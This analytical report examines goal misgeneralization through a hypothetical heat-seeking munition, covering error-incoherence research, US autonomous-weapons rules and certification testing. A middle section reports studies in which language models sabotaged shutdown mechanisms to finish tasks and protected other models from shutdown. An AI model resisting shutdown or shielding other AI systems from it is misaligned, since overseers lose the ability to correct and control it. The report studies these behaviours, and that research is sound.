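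The effect of model size was less consistent. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less scattered on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors became more scattered or stayed about the same, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they got better at targeting the right point before they could reach it reliably.

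Averaging groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini also reduced the variance of its errors roughly in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. A munition can't average across flights, because it strikes only once.

### Biased toward what?

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers because "bias is only defined relative to a target". The munition's bias therefore depends on what its target is taken to be. In one set of trials, it hit the hot lorry 95% of the time and the cool radar vehicle 5% of the time. If hitting the radar vehicle scores 1 and hitting the lorry scores 0, every flight should score 1 when the target is the radar vehicle and 0 when it is the hottest object.

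| Target | Bias<sup>2</sup> | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hottest object | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Both rows describe the same flights, with the same variance. But the errors are almost entirely consistent by the developers' standard and almost entirely random by the standard of a team that wanted a heat-seeking weapon. The measure can therefore describe a failure only after someone has specified what counts as success. The researchers had no such standard for open-ended answers to the safety questions, and reported only how much the answers varied.

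They also divide bias into the system's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people wanted. They believe the second was negligible in their tasks. In the munition's simulator it was zero, because *R*<sub>radar</sub> rewarded exactly the right hits, so all of the munition's bias toward lorries is a departure from its training objective.

A system can make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. A bomb with a bent fin might land 10 metres east of its target every time, which is a capability failure even though the error is all bias. Similarly, a language model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it in every attempt without pursuing any outcome. To separate these cases from the lorry strike, a tester would have to move the target or put an obstacle in the way, and measuring scatter cannot replace that test.

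Random-looking results do not rule out a goal. A good poker player varies when to bluff, because opponents would exploit a fixed pattern. Someone who compared each decision with a single "right" move would find a lot of variance, even though every decision served the aim of winning.

### The dispute over the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics argued that their measure of incoherence cannot support this conclusion, partly because it ignores the size of the error. A system with almost no errors can still score as highly incoherent if its few mistakes are scattered, while a broken system that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

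Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, agreed about the broken system but replied that a capable system with scattered errors would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. He said the purpose was to find out what kind of errors remain as systems improve, rather than how many.

That reply is reasonable when the test conditions resemble the conditions of use, but for the munition they differed. In the simulator it hit its target nearly every time, and if its rare misses were scattered, its error-incoherence was close to 1. Near a hot lorry, the same network's error-incoherence is 0.05. A tester who had only the simulator's figure would have expected accidents like the cloud miss and had no warning of the lorry strike.

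Another objection was that question difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and haphazard mistakes, since models reason for longer about harder questions and any system makes more haphazard mistakes on those. Hägele and colleagues had anticipated this by comparing longer-than-usual attempts at each question with shorter ones. The longer attempts were more scattered even though they were about as accurate. A critic replied that some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible. The experiment does not rule this out, so the pattern could be due to the questions rather than the models.

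Critics also said that the researchers had overstated the effect of model size, and that a bias caused by inability differs from one caused by a tendency to aim at the wrong thing. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it. In the new version, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein replied to the second criticism that inability could itself cause a tendency. That may be true, but the measure still cannot distinguish a goal failure from a consistent lack of skill.

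### An apparent wish to survive

Sometimes researchers agree that a system's behaviour is purposeful but disagree about the purpose. Palisade Research reported that some language models working through a set of mathematics problems interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda re-examined the behaviour by changing the models' instructions.

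In their version, the user tells the model to keep requesting problems until there are none left and then submit its answers. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the model down. A model that makes the request cannot finish its task. They counted anything other than an immediate request as non-compliance, even if the model looked around first and then made the request. They ran each variation 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

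| What the model knew | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown mattered more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown came after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The models o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three variations. When Gemini failed to comply after a warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the problems or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the resistance came from conflicting instructions. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it expected to be replaced, but the models did not resist at all in that case.

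This test distinguishes two rival descriptions of the model's goal. "Trying to survive" and "trying to finish the problems" both fit the original behaviour, but they predict different results once the instructions rank the shutdown first or the problems are already done. The test also shows that a run can count as non-compliance without breaking any instruction about shutdown. In the first row of the table, 93% of runs count as non-compliance, but nobody had told the model to allow a shutdown, and it was trying to follow its instruction to finish the problems.

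The researchers do not rule out a mild preference for survival, and they do not claim that their wording would work in other settings. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Gemini's reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning and 89% of those with one, so its behaviour in these runs may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

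Palisade's clearer instructions had reduced resistance to shutdown but not eliminated it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried those instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Some models still sabotaged the shutdown to finish a simple task, and how often they did so depended on how clearly and strongly they were told to allow it. Surprisingly, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put general rules, than when it came from the user.

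A reader and one of the study's researchers disagreed about how much the Google DeepMind study explains away. The reader argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, so a model that works this out is showing exactly the reasoning that people worry about, even if a clear instruction can override it. The researcher replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular task is different from having a general tendency to resist, instilled by training. In his view, the first is enough to explain the results, although they do not rule out the second. On either view, the model pursued an outcome that its developers did not want, and the disagreement is about how widely it would do so.

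Fortune (2026) covers a University of California study in which newer AI models acted to protect other models from being shut down, and did so more when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the way people protect one another in their training text, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity. These explanations could be tested against each other the way Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested survival against task completion, for example by replacing the threatened model with an ordinary program that nobody would feel sympathy for.

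Experiments like these take little effort because a tester can change a language model's instructions without changing its weights. The munition takes no instructions, so its developers could make it prioritize radar vehicles over heat only by retraining it, which would produce a different network from the one that hit the lorry.

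## What do weapons rules count as a failure?

An armed force may have to decide whether to field a weapon like the munition before researchers agree whether its network has a goal. In the United States, the main rules for that decision are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect that January and replaced a 2012 directive. The 2023 directive defines failure by what people intended, so officials can apply the definition without attributing a goal to the weapon.

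Under this directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. The munition would count as autonomous because "radar vehicles" is a general type of target, not a specific group. An autonomous weapon built for attack generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

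### Intended, designed and targeted

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of "intended functionality", or an inability to "perform as intended or designed". The lorry strike counts as a failure whether the munition competently pursued heat or mistook the lorry for a radar vehicle, because its developers meant it to hit radar vehicles and it hit something else. As with Kripke's stuck gear, whether the machine failed depends on what people wanted it to do.

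If the munition could recognize radar vehicles and flew at the lorry anyway, that probably still counts as a failure under the first half of the weapons rules' definition, because a munition that flies at lorries has lost its intended function, whatever it was able to do. The word "inability" suits a lack of skill better than a wrong goal. On the definition from Shah and colleagues, a system with a goal failure is capable of the intended task, so a manufacturer's lawyer might argue that the munition was able to perform as intended but didn't.

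The directive's other main term, "unintended engagement", also depends on intentions. It applies when a weapon strikes people or things that its commanders or operators did not intend US forces to attack. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so a weapon can hit its intended target and still cause an unintended engagement. The table applies both definitions to several cases.

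| Event | Failure? | Unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| The munition hits a civilian lorry | Yes | Yes |
| The munition veers out of cloud into an empty field | Yes | Probably not |
| A guided bomb hits a school because somebody mistyped a coordinate | Yes | Yes |
| The munition hits a different radar vehicle from the one the commander chose | Arguable | Only if that vehicle was not a US target at all |
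| The munition hits the right vehicle and kills an unacceptable number of bystanders | Arguable | Yes |

According to the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, so it does not require removing all risk by never attacking. By this measure, hitting a lorry matters more than missing over empty ground. Suppose that in 100 flights the munition misses harmlessly ten times in cloud and hits one lorry. With a new sensor, 100 flights produce one harmless miss and five lorry strikes. Failures fall from eleven to six, but unintended engagements rise from one to five, so the sensor has increased the risk as the directive measures it.

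### A list of causes

The definition of failure comes with an explicitly incomplete list of possible causes: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy actions and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

Some goal failures fit this list easily. If a bomb hits a school because of a mistaken coordinate, an investigator can find the wrong digit. The cause is human error if somebody mistyped it, or a malfunction if a faulty memory chip changed it.

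The lorry strike is harder to classify. The munition's hardware worked, and nobody made a coding error. An investigator could call the simulator's hot generators a human error, but by that standard nearly every design flaw would be one. The strike most resembles the effect of a decoy, since an enemy could draw the munition away by lighting a fire, but the lorry's driver was not trying to attract a weapon.

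That leaves "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which fits the cloud miss just as well. The phrase describes the circumstances that exposed the problem, not the tendency the munition had since training. It may also stop fitting after the first accident. Once the armed force knows that the munition can strike hot lorries, another such strike is hardly unanticipated, although the munition behaves exactly as before.

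Nothing on the list refers to learned behaviour. The list is older than the research on goal misgeneralization. An extract published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) shows that the 2012 version began with nearly the same causes, from human error to cyber-attacks. The list is open-ended, so an investigator could add "learned response to the wrong feature" without contradicting it. But testers are more likely to look for a cause already on the list.

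### What the tests have to show

Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. The earlier text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), called for measures to "ensure" this, which no finite set of tests could do.

The weapon must also complete its attacks within limits of time, place and other conditions that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. This safeguard would help more with the cloud miss than with the lorry strike. Engineers could program the munition to break off whenever its camera shows only grey. Near the lorry, the picture is clear and the approach is steady, so there may be no signal to trigger the safeguard. A human supervisor would also see a well-controlled approach and would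 have to identify the lorry to know that anything was wrong.

The directive requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" as part of testing. The 2012 wording covered only behaviour that resulted from the effects of complex environments on the system. The 2023 text drops this qualification, so the duty can extend to behaviour that comes from training. This is probably the best basis in the directive for requiring testers to search for goal failures, although it does not specifically require tests such as placing a hot lorry in front of the munition.

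For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". The result depends on how those requirements describe the conditions of use. If they describe only the conditions in the simulator, the munition meets them. The directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for concrete, testable requirements for all of a weapon's *non-AI* elements. For AI, the under secretary and the department's chief AI officer must turn general ethical principles into testable requirements. The munition's tendency to fly at heat comes from its AI, and the directive gives less detail about what testers should require of AI.

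Before fielding a weapon, officials must verify that someone will monitor it for changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors". However one describes the munition, flying at lorries is unintended, and the developers could try to correct it by retraining the network with cold radar vehicles.

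The retrained network would need new tests. The directive's rules for testing changes focus on new "operating states" and the transitions between them, which suits software with distinct modes, such as searching and attacking. Retraining could give the munition a new tendency without adding a mode, so testers would have to rely on the rules' broader phrase "other relevant changes".

Monitoring may also be weaker in practice than on paper. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review in which the US Government Accountability Office questioned officials working on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The review judged the projects against guidelines from 2021 rather than the directive, and some projects were at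 an early stage, so this is not direct evidence that anyone broke the weapons rules.

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year. News coverage up to early December shows no published revision. For instance, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new command for unmanned weapons but doesn't mention a revised directive.

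This silence is weak evidence that the directive is unchanged, because the Pentagon does not announce every policy change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without public disclosure. The 2023 definitions of "failure" and "unintended engagement" are the latest known.

The targeting doctrine could make those definitions harder to apply. It foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, although a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If commanders specify only a type of target and an area, their intentions will cover fewer cases. Those intentions would still exclude a civilian lorry, but might not determine whether a radar vehicle parked at a civilian airport was a target.

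A week after the president's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) treated the 2023 text as current and warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was also concerned that an enemy might deliberately trigger such accidents so that host countries would restrict US forces. An enemy who knew that the munition pursues heat could do this by leaving a hot engine outside a clinic. The directive's list of causes includes "decoys", which covers the engine, but has no comparable term for a passing lorry, even though the munition responds to both in the same way.

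Public proposals for the update have focused on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for tighter definitions of the types of weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A bad choice made by software at headquarters could then count as the weapon's own failure, but the standard for calling the choice bad would not change.

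The president's order could bring something close to the language of goals into weapons policy. The updated directive has to be consistent with a policy that military AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives people give it. In the simulator, the munition was highly reliable, but the developers had a problem with steerability.

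Because *R*<sub>hot</sub> and *R*<sub>radar</sub> were equal on every simulated flight, the choice between them made no difference to the munition's behaviour. Testers could look for this problem without deciding what the network is pursuing, by retraining it with the other reward and seeing whether it behaves differently near a hot lorry. The word "internal" is less helpful, because officials could read it as requiring evidence about what happens inside the network, which this test would not provide.

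### When nothing has broken

Safety engineers have long dealt with accidents in which every part worked. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the craft's legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. On that account, the legs moved as expected and the software followed its requirements. The designers had used the signal as a sign of landing, much as the munition used heat as a sign of a radar vehicle.

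Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, analysts first list the control actions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, such as shutting off the engines too early or steering toward a civilian vehicle. They then look for reasons the controller might take them, such as wrong information about the situation or a bad rule for acting on it. The sceptic and the defender would list the same dangerous action and disagree only about the reason for it. The munition has a single network, so the analysts may find no separate parts to examine.

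Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general standard for system safety. Engineers who use it look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. A hazard can exist even when no component is broken, so engineers could list "munition steers toward hot civilian vehicles" as a hazard.

The standard also recognizes that engineers can seldom estimate how often software will fail, so they grade it by how much control it has and how severe an accident could be. The munition's network has full control of an explosive weapon, so it would get the highest grade and the most thorough checks. These include an analysis of the code, but that would not reveal a trained network's attraction to heat.

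IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones. A random failure comes from physical deterioration. A systematic failure has a definite cause that people can remove only by changing, for example, the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. The lorry strike and the cloud miss are both systematic because they come from the design, whereas it would be a random failure if a memory chip wore out and changed a bomb's coordinates. This distinction is much the same as the one between badly designed and broken machines, so it does not separate goal failures from capability failures.

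ISO 21448 comes closer to the munition's problem, though it applies to road vehicles. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned, such as a crash caused by a working camera system that fails to recognize an unusual obstacle. Engineers trace the harm to the conditions that triggered it and to a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on performance.

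The cloud miss came from a performance limit triggered by thick cloud. The lorry strike could count as either a specification gap or a performance limit, because the developers' specification for the simulator never included a radar vehicle cooler than its surroundings, and the finished network performed badly on a hotter object. ISO 21448 also requires engineers to search for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, as the munition's developers should have done.

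British defence policy relies on intentions much as the US directive does. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements ethical principles that include reliability. Under the reliability principle, an AI system should meet its intended design criteria and perform as people expect.

### Recording a goal failure without the word "goal"

An investigator could record the lorry strike under any of the categories below. The last two columns show whether each category would also cover the cloud miss and a miss caused by a worn fin on one munition.

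| Category | Lorry strike | Cloud miss | Worn fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended engagement (Directive 3000.09) | Yes | Only if it hits someone or something | Only if it hits someone or something |
| Unintended system behaviour (Directive 3000.09) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result of a hazard (MIL-STD-882E) | Yes | If it could do harm | If it could do harm |
| Systematic failure (IEC 61508) | Yes | Yes | No |
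| Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lack of steerability (NSPM-11) | Yes | No | No |

Only the definition of steerability separates the lorry strike from the cloud miss, and it does so by referring to the pursuit of objectives. Objectives are close to goals, but people give these ones to the system, so the definition does not require the system to have a goal of its own. Steerability is also a property that developers should secure in advance rather than a category for classifying accidents.

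Functional insufficiency is probably the most useful category for an accident report, because the engineer has to state the condition that triggers the problem. The category doesn't cover how competently the weapon reaches the wrong target. That competence makes a goal failure especially dangerous, but an engineer can add a measurement of it. The entry might read: "In clear air, with an object hotter than the radar vehicle in view, the munition steers around obstacles to the hotter object and hits it in 95% of trials." The sceptic and the defender could both accept that entry, and a commander could use it to decide where not to send the munition.

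## What does weapons certification lose if the line cannot be drawn cleanly?

An investigator writes that entry after the munition has hit a lorry. A certifier, the official who decides whether a weapon is safe enough to use, has to judge the weapon before then, using only test results. Knowing that a weapon pursues the wrong thing would help the certifier predict where it will do harm, whether safeguards will stop it and whether a more skilful version would be safer. Testers can measure most of this without settling the argument about goals, but only if they know which conditions to test.

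### Three hundred flights without a failure

Suppose that the munition completes 300 test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1% per flight, the chance of such a run would be

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. This gives testers a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. More generally, after *n* trials with no failures, the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

The bound holds only if the test flights resemble real missions. Suppose no test flight included a hot lorry, but 10% of real missions do, and the munition hits the lorry on 95% of those. It would then hit a lorry on 9.5% of real missions, more than nine times the upper bound.

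The flights also have to be independent. The munition always responds to the same images in the same way, so if the testers run 20 simulated scenes 15 times each, they have 20 independent results rather than 300, and the upper bound rises to 14%.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies independence as one of eight assumptions behind them. It covers AI agents that help commanders plan and coordinate. Each step such an agent takes affects the next, so its errors are related, and a tester who treats them as independent will think the results more precise than they are. Richard and colleagues say that confidence in a weapon requires a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting the two, and they consider the argument the weakest of the three for AI agents.

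Their review does not cover older kinds of machine learning, and they infer the problems from how the agents and the tests work rather than from field trials. But the munition's 300 flights have the same weakness. The claim is clear and the evidence is sound, but the certifier lacks a reason to believe that the flights represent use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise warns that black-box components, whose workings people cannot follow, make performance in untested scenarios unknown.

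A certifier who suspected that the munition pursued heat would need far fewer flights. The chance that it would spare a hot lorry twice in a row is 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25%, so two flights with a hot lorry would almost certainly reveal the heat-seeking that 300 other flights had not.

### One hundred munitions with the same network

A failure rate also gives little indication of how many weapons will fail together. Suppose a commander launches 100 munitions on each mission. In one case, each munition has an independent 1% chance of failing. In the other, all 100 carry the same network, which always fails when a certain trigger is present, so all 100 fail together on the 1% of missions where that trigger occurs.

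| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10<sup>200</sup> | 1% |
| Standard deviation | About 1 | About 10 |

The average failure rate is 1% whether munitions fail independently or share a trigger, but only a shared trigger can plausibly turn one mission into 100 strikes on lorries. A shared trigger also makes a backup munition useless, because both munitions will fail on 1% of missions, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

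Testers should also count missions rather than munitions when failures share a trigger. If they launch 100 munitions on each of three missions and none fails, they have sampled the conditions only three times. The 95% upper bound on the share of missions where the trigger occurs is then 63%.

Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular tasks, can fail together for the same reason. Tests of a single system cannot reveal this, and they suggest buying from a range of suppliers. That would help the munition's buyers only if the suppliers also trained their networks differently. Two companies that used the simulator with the hot generators could easily both produce networks that fly at lorries.

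Munitions can also fail together without having a goal. A hundred munitions whose cameras came from the same faulty batch could all fail in the same light, and a hundred that entered the same cloud could all miss. The figures in the right-hand column would fit any of these causes. To tell the causes apart, testers have to look at what the munitions do when they fail.

### What pursuit adds to the danger

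A munition that pursues heat will steer around a pylon to hit a lorry, whereas one that can no longer detect the ground might hit the lorry only by chance. This difference affects how much protection a certifier can expect from a safeguard.

Suppose that nets around a lorry park stop 80% of approaches. A munition that makes one pass gets through 20% of the time. If it can circle back and try up to five times, and each attempt has the same chance, it gets through with a probability of

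1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.67.

A certifier who assumed a single pass would have underestimated the danger by more than a factor of three. The estimate is still too low if the munition can get around the nets.

More skill can make a goal failure worse, as Ngo and colleagues argue with their example of a planner that predicts the results of its actions well but misjudges how good those results are. They conclude that measures that normally help a system cope with new conditions may have no effect, or do harm, when its goal is wrong.

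Suppose the munition flies 1,000 missions and a hot lorry attracts it on 40 of them. With its old guidance, it reaches 60% of the objects it flies at, and with new guidance it reaches 95%.

| | Old guidance | New guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicles hit | 576 | 912 |
| Lorries hit | 24 | 38 |
| Nothing hit | 400 | 50 |

With the change, the number of missions that fail to hit a radar vehicle drops from 424 to 88, but lorry strikes rise by more than half. A certifier who looked only at the first figure would approve the change.

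The argument depends on being able to improve a system's predictions without changing how it scores them. Ngo and colleagues offer planners that separate the two as a source of useful intuitions, but the munition has only a single network. Further training might improve its steering and also teach it to recognize radar vehicles, which could reduce strikes on lorries. A certifier therefore can't infer from the label "goal failure" that a more skilful munition will be more dangerous, and has to test the new version by flying it past hot lorries again.

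### Tests that need no label

Once testers suspect a trigger, they can study the error without deciding what to call it. They first repeat the scene with small changes in the wind and starting position, and record the munition's consistency, which is how often it ends up at the same object. If it hits the hot lorry on 57 of 60 flights, its consistency is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 98%.

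The testers then put an obstacle on the direct route. If the munition still hits the lorry on 54 of 60 flights, or 90%, its recovery is

0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95,

so the obstacle made almost no difference. Next they force a miss by towing the lorry aside at the last moment, and count how often the munition turns back toward it within a minute. This is its rate of re-approach.

They also have to separate the proxy from the intended target, which they can do by cooling the lorry's engine and running the radar vehicle's generator. The table gives the expected results of three faults when a radar vehicle and a hotter lorry are both within range.

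| Test | Attraction to heat | Camera blinded by cloud | Bent fin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scene | Hits the lorry | Lands in scattered places | Lands 10 metres east of the radar vehicle |
| Block the route | Goes round and hits the lorry | Still lands in scattered places | Goes round and lands 10 metres east of the radar vehicle |
| Swap the temperatures | Hits the radar vehicle | No change | No change |
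| Move the object away | Turns back toward the lorry | Does not turn back | Turns back toward the radar vehicle |

The blinded camera and the bent fin are both capability failures, but their results differ in every row except the swap. The bent fin and the attraction to heat both produce consistent errors, but moving the objects shows which one the munition is steering toward. Certifiers can use these differences to decide what to fix and where to forbid flights. The tests do not settle whether heat itself is the munition's target or is wrongly treated as a sign of a radar vehicle, but the danger to the lorry is the same in both cases.

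US test procedures already allow such results to be recorded. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of weapons and other systems that use AI, includes a count of how often a system performs "unintended tasks". It also requires test data that the developers have never seen, including some from outside the range of the training data. A tester who had not built the simulator might well think to include a lorry with a running engine.

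But the manual excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train the hypothetical munition, until test procedures for it have matured. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples of correct answers, so it would cover a second network trained to imitate the munition but would not cover the original. Directive 3000.09 would still require testing of the original, but testers would have less guidance.

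These tests also assume that the right target stays the same. Richard and colleagues imagine an AI agent that reorders priorities for several levels of command as a battle develops. The commander may want the change if new intelligence has arrived, but it is an error if the agent has misread the commander's intent. The two cases look identical from outside, and Richard and colleagues find no accepted test criterion for telling them apart.

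A tester could make some progress by recording all the inputs to such a mission and replaying it without the new intelligence. If the priorities still changed, something other than the intelligence caused the change. The tester would still have to judge whether the change suited the commander's intent, and measures of consistency or recovery provide no standard for that judgment.

### When nobody knows the trigger

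The tests in the table are easy to design after an accident, because the testers then know about the lorry. Before an accident, they have to find the trigger among everything that might vary.

Flying missions at random reliably finds only common triggers. If one mission in 100 includes the trigger, 300 random missions have a 95% chance of including it at least once. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is 26%.

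Testers often save effort by dividing scenes into groups and trying one example from each, assuming the system treats everything in a group alike. Richard and colleagues show how this can fail with an example in which an AI agent proposes to reassign two military units. One move is routine, but the other would leave the main attacking force unprotected just before it advances. A tester who put both under "reassigning a unit" and tried only the first would miss the problem. Similarly, a tester might put all civilian lorries in one group and fly the munition past one with a cold engine, without learning how it responds to one with a hot engine.

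Combining features systematically is more thorough. Suppose testers list 20 features, each present or absent, such as a running lorry engine, a running generator, rain and a nearby road. These allow more than a million possible scenes, but eight well-chosen ones cover every combination of any two features. If both vehicles are in every scene, at least one scene will pair a hot lorry with a cold radar vehicle. The method can miss a trigger that requires three features at once, and it will miss any feature nobody listed.

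Another approach does not require developers to list the cues a network might have learned. *DoD Manual 5000.101* notes that repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models, and mentions differential testing, which compares how different systems respond to the same input. The munition's developers could train ten networks with different starting weights and look for scenes in which they choose different targets. Disagreement would be a warning sign that the training had not fully determined what counts as a target. But if heat is much easier to learn than the shape of an antenna, all ten networks might learn to rely on heat and choose the lorry.

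*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that testing cannot solve this problem, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". It lists goal misgeneralization among the risks of autonomous weapons, and gives the hypothetical example of a surveillance drone that should track enemy movements but starts tracking aid convoys. The paper says that the drone interprets the convoys as "suspicious", which suggests that it has the right goal but has misidentified the convoys, so the example has the same ambiguity as the lorry strike. A hypothetical example also gives no evidence of how often such failures occur, and an armed force could test for this one by driving a convoy past the drone.

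Classifying a failure as a goal failure rather than a skill failure would not reveal an unknown trigger either. The idea of a wrong goal is still useful before an accident, because it gives testers something specific to look for. Testers who take it seriously will ask what else was true of every target in training, and one answer might be that they were all hot. Testers who think only about lack of skill are more likely to make the task harder, with more wind, worse light or faster targets, and the munition could pass all of those tests.

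### Four ways to certify without settling the question

A certifier could ignore goals and work from a list of hazards, as engineers do in aviation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that aviation grades possible failures from minor to catastrophic and sets lower target probabilities for more severe grades, with catastrophic failures kept below 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour. This approach focuses on the harm, and the sceptic and the defender would agree on the entry "munition hits a civilian vehicle".

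Its main weakness is that somebody has to estimate the probability. Supporting a figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours of munition flight without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Aviation also relies on software that behaves predictably enough for engineers to reason about it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says that modern machine learning typically has no formal theory to guarantee behaviour, and that testers cannot try all conditions. A list of hazards can also overstate how well barriers protect, unless somebody has measured whether the munition goes round them.

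Graded measures would supply some of the missing information. A certifier could set limits on the munition's consistency, recovery and re-approach near objects it must not hit, instead of asking whether it has a goal. These measures do not depend on a theory of goals, and they make different weapons easier to compare.

But whether a high score is good depends on the object. A buyer wants a recovery of 0.95 when the munition is flying at a radar vehicle, so the certifier must first decide which objects are forbidden. The scores cover only the scenes testers tried, and a manufacturer could choose scenes that suit its product. There is also no obvious place to set the limit. Richard and colleagues consider a similar choice, how much an agent's behaviour may change before testers have to approve it again, to be a primary unresolved problem.

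Designers could instead give the munition a separate objective that people can read. One component would store the target type, "radar vehicle". A second, learned component would identify each object in view, and a third would steer toward an object of the stored type. After a strike on a lorry, engineers could check the records. If the second component had identified the lorry as a radar vehicle, the strike would be a capability failure caused by misidentification. If it had correctly identified the lorry and the munition had flown there anyway, the steering was not following the stored objective. Engineers could then settle much of the dispute between the sceptic and the defender from the records.

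The best objection is that the lorry would be no safer. The recognition component would still have learned from a simulator in which every radar vehicle was hot, so it might identify any hot object as one. The stored words would be readable, but the network's criteria for a radar vehicle would still be hidden in its weights. A second network could check each target before the munition attacks. If it rejected 90% of lorries and its errors were independent of the first network's, strikes would fall from 95% to 9.5% of flights near a hot lorry. If the second network had also learned to rely on heat, it would approve nearly all the lorries.

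Some limits do not require the weapon to recognize anything. Ordinary software can compare the munition's position with a map and prevent an attack within 2 kilometres of a road. Richard and colleagues recommend having a separate program check rules like this before an agent takes a serious action. They note that such rules work best for a mission's boundaries, because its overall aim is usually too vague for a program to check.

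The fourth response is to restrict the munition's use where the question is unresolved. Makers of self-driving cars already state the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car. A certifier could similarly approve the munition only for areas without civilian traffic, which would protect lorries even if nobody had considered the role of heat. The certifier could also make the approval expire if the conditions change.

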